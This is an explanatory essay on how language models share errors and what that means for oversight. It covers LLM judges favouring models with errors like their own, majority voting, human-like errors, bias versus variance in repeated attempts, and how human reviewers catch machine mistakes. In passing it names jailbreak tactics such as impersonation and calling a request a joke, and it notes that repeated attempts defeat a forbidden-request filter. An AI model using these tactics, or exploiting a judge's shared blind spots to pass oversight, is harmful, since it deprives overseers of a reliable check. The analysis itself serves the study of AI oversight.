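*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on large multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models in one set of results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models in another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Corrected for chance in the same way as misclassification agreement, the two agreement rates are about 0.40 and 0.34. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did accurate models from different companies.

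Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They extended error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each option. The measure still corrects for accuracy, so the growing similarity is not just a result of better models agreeing on right answers.

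Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. If a test's official answer is wrong, the best models will tend to agree on the correct one and be marked wrong together. Neither study's main analysis separates out such questions. These errors are unlikely to explain all the agreement, given how much the weaker models agree too.

Shared errors bias models that judge other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the official answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models with errors like their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. According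 to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would make the same mistake itself.

Taking the majority answer from many models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. But 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group knows the answers.

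Combining models can be useful. In the medical study, groups of models generally did as well as the best single model or better. But the researchers weighted each model by its past accuracy and allowed five diagnoses per patient, while a plain vote weights all models equally and keeps only one answer.

A person may therefore give a more useful second opinion than another model would, even if the person is less accurate. For instance, models were more like one another than like people in which grid puzzles they solved.

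### Making machines err like people

Schneier and Sanders suggest two kinds of remedy. One is to build new systems for catching machine mistakes, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a person would find intolerable. The other is to make the mistakes more human, for example by penalising a model more heavily in training for errors that people can't understand.

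Some researchers would go further and make the whole system more human. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture proposed replacing large networks that nobody understands with systems that reason in human-like steps and have abilities within the human range. Such a system should be about as safe as a person, for the same reasons. Institutions would also know how to manage it, because they have centuries of experience managing people.

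*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, considers copying the brain's sensory systems, fine-tuning networks on brain recordings and building designs inspired by human cognition. People cope fairly well with unfamiliar situations, usually explore safely and cooperate with one another, and the hope is that machines built more like brains would do the same.

CORnet-S, a brain-inspired vision model, copied the layout of the brain's visual areas and predicted neural activity well, but its errors were no more human-like than an ordinary network's. Copying one feature of the brain therefore does not guarantee human-like errors, let alone human caution. Cognitive emulation aims more directly at reasoning that people can follow, but the 2023 proposal includes no experiment on whether the resulting errors would be human-like.

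A system that successfully copied people would bring other problems, because it might also be prejudiced, deceitful and careless. Language models already have some human weaknesses, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true. Schneier and Sanders note that some of the best ways to make a model break its rules also work on people, like pretending to be someone else or saying that a request is only a joke. A human reviewer could fall for the same tricks.

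Much of what keeps people from doing harm is also external. A dishonest clerk can process only so many files a day, has colleagues who may notice, and can go to prison. A program with the same tendencies could run as thousands of copies without any of those limits.

Human-like errors are useful mostly because they are predictable, and a machine can be predictable without resembling a person. Zhou and colleagues propose training models on data about which questions people expect to be hard and which wrong answers people fail to notice. They also suggest teaching models to decline to answer more often. A model that reliably declined when it would otherwise be wrong would show reviewers which questions need their attention, without having to share their blind spots.

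### Consistent and erratic failures

Whether a failure can be predicted also depends on whether it happens every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

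Suppose two models each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A always gets the same 60% right and the other 40% wrong. Model B has a 60% chance of being right each time it answers any question. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, both have an average squared error of 0.40. Model A's error is all bias. Model B's error is made up of 0.16 from bias, which is (1 − 0.6)², and 0.24 from variance, so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 60%.

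If a user asks each question 25 times and takes the majority answer, model B's accuracy rises to about 85%, while model A's remains at 60%. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on difficult science questions. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged.

They also tested other reasoning models on general knowledge, programming and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers divided the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones, the longer ones were much less consistent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to harder questions taking longer. Larger models in one family were more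 consistent on easy questions but, if anything, slightly less consistent on the hardest ones.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks all had clear right answers, and they warn that bias could outweigh variance where developers have trained a system towards a badly chosen goal. More variance within one model does not contradict the finding that different models share errors, because two models may each vary in their answers to a question and still give the same wrong answer most often.

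Consistent and erratic failures need different safeguards. Developers can find a consistent failure by testing, because it will happen again, and then retrain the model or keep it away from such cases. Repeating the question will not expose this kind of failure, so the check has to come from a person or system that makes different errors. An erratic failure may not show up in a test, and a system that passed yesterday can fail today on the same input. Repeated attempts are a good defence while the system is only giving answers. They are much less useful once it acts, because it cannot send a payment 25 times and keep the majority result. When a system acts, it is safer to make its actions reversible, limit their size or require approval for those that cannot be undone.

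### What decides whether a difference helps

Whether different errors help depends first on who is checking. A specialist who could have done the task alone, and who later learns which answers were right, can make good use of the difference. The non-experts in Zhou and colleagues' study often could not recognise a wrong answer, so it hardly matters how much their own mistakes would have differed from the model's. A second language model has more knowledge than they do but is likely to make some of the same errors as the first.

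People also need time to check a machine's work. A doctor can compare a surprising diagnosis with the patient's records. The safety driver in Uber's test car would have had about a second to act on the software's first prediction of a collision, too little time for seeing the road differently from the software to help much. When a person has to take over at short notice, it matters more that they know beforehand where the machine is likely to fail.

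When there are too many cases to review them all, it helps if the reviewer can predict where the machine will err and makes different errors from it. Suppose the reviewer has time to check a fifth of the output of the machine that is wrong on 5% of cases. If they choose cases at random and their errors are independent of the machine's, they catch 80% of the errors in the cases they check, or 16% of all its errors. If the fifth of cases that the machine marks as least certain contains 80% of its errors, a reviewer who checks those cases could catch up to 64% of the total. If those cases are also hard for people, and the reviewer catches only 28% of the errors in them, the total is still 22%. In this example, knowing where to look helps more than making independent errors, and having both helps far more than having either alone.

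Average error rates don't describe the risk from an attacker, who can search for failures and will find the rare input that a test missed, as adversarial examples show. A reviewer with different weaknesses helps because an alteration that reverses a network's answer usually has little effect on a person who has time to look. But the reviewer has to see the input, and nobody looks at every image a car's camera records. Erratic behaviour doesn't protect a system from a persistent attacker. If a forbidden request succeeds on 1% of independent attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

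Finally, the harm from a shared error depends on how many decisions it affects. The same fault can send a whole fleet of cars into a closed lane, or get one person rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, in which case rejecting them was correct. The rest would gain little by applying to another employer that used a different model, but a human recruiter who was no more accurate and made different mistakes might have interviewed them.
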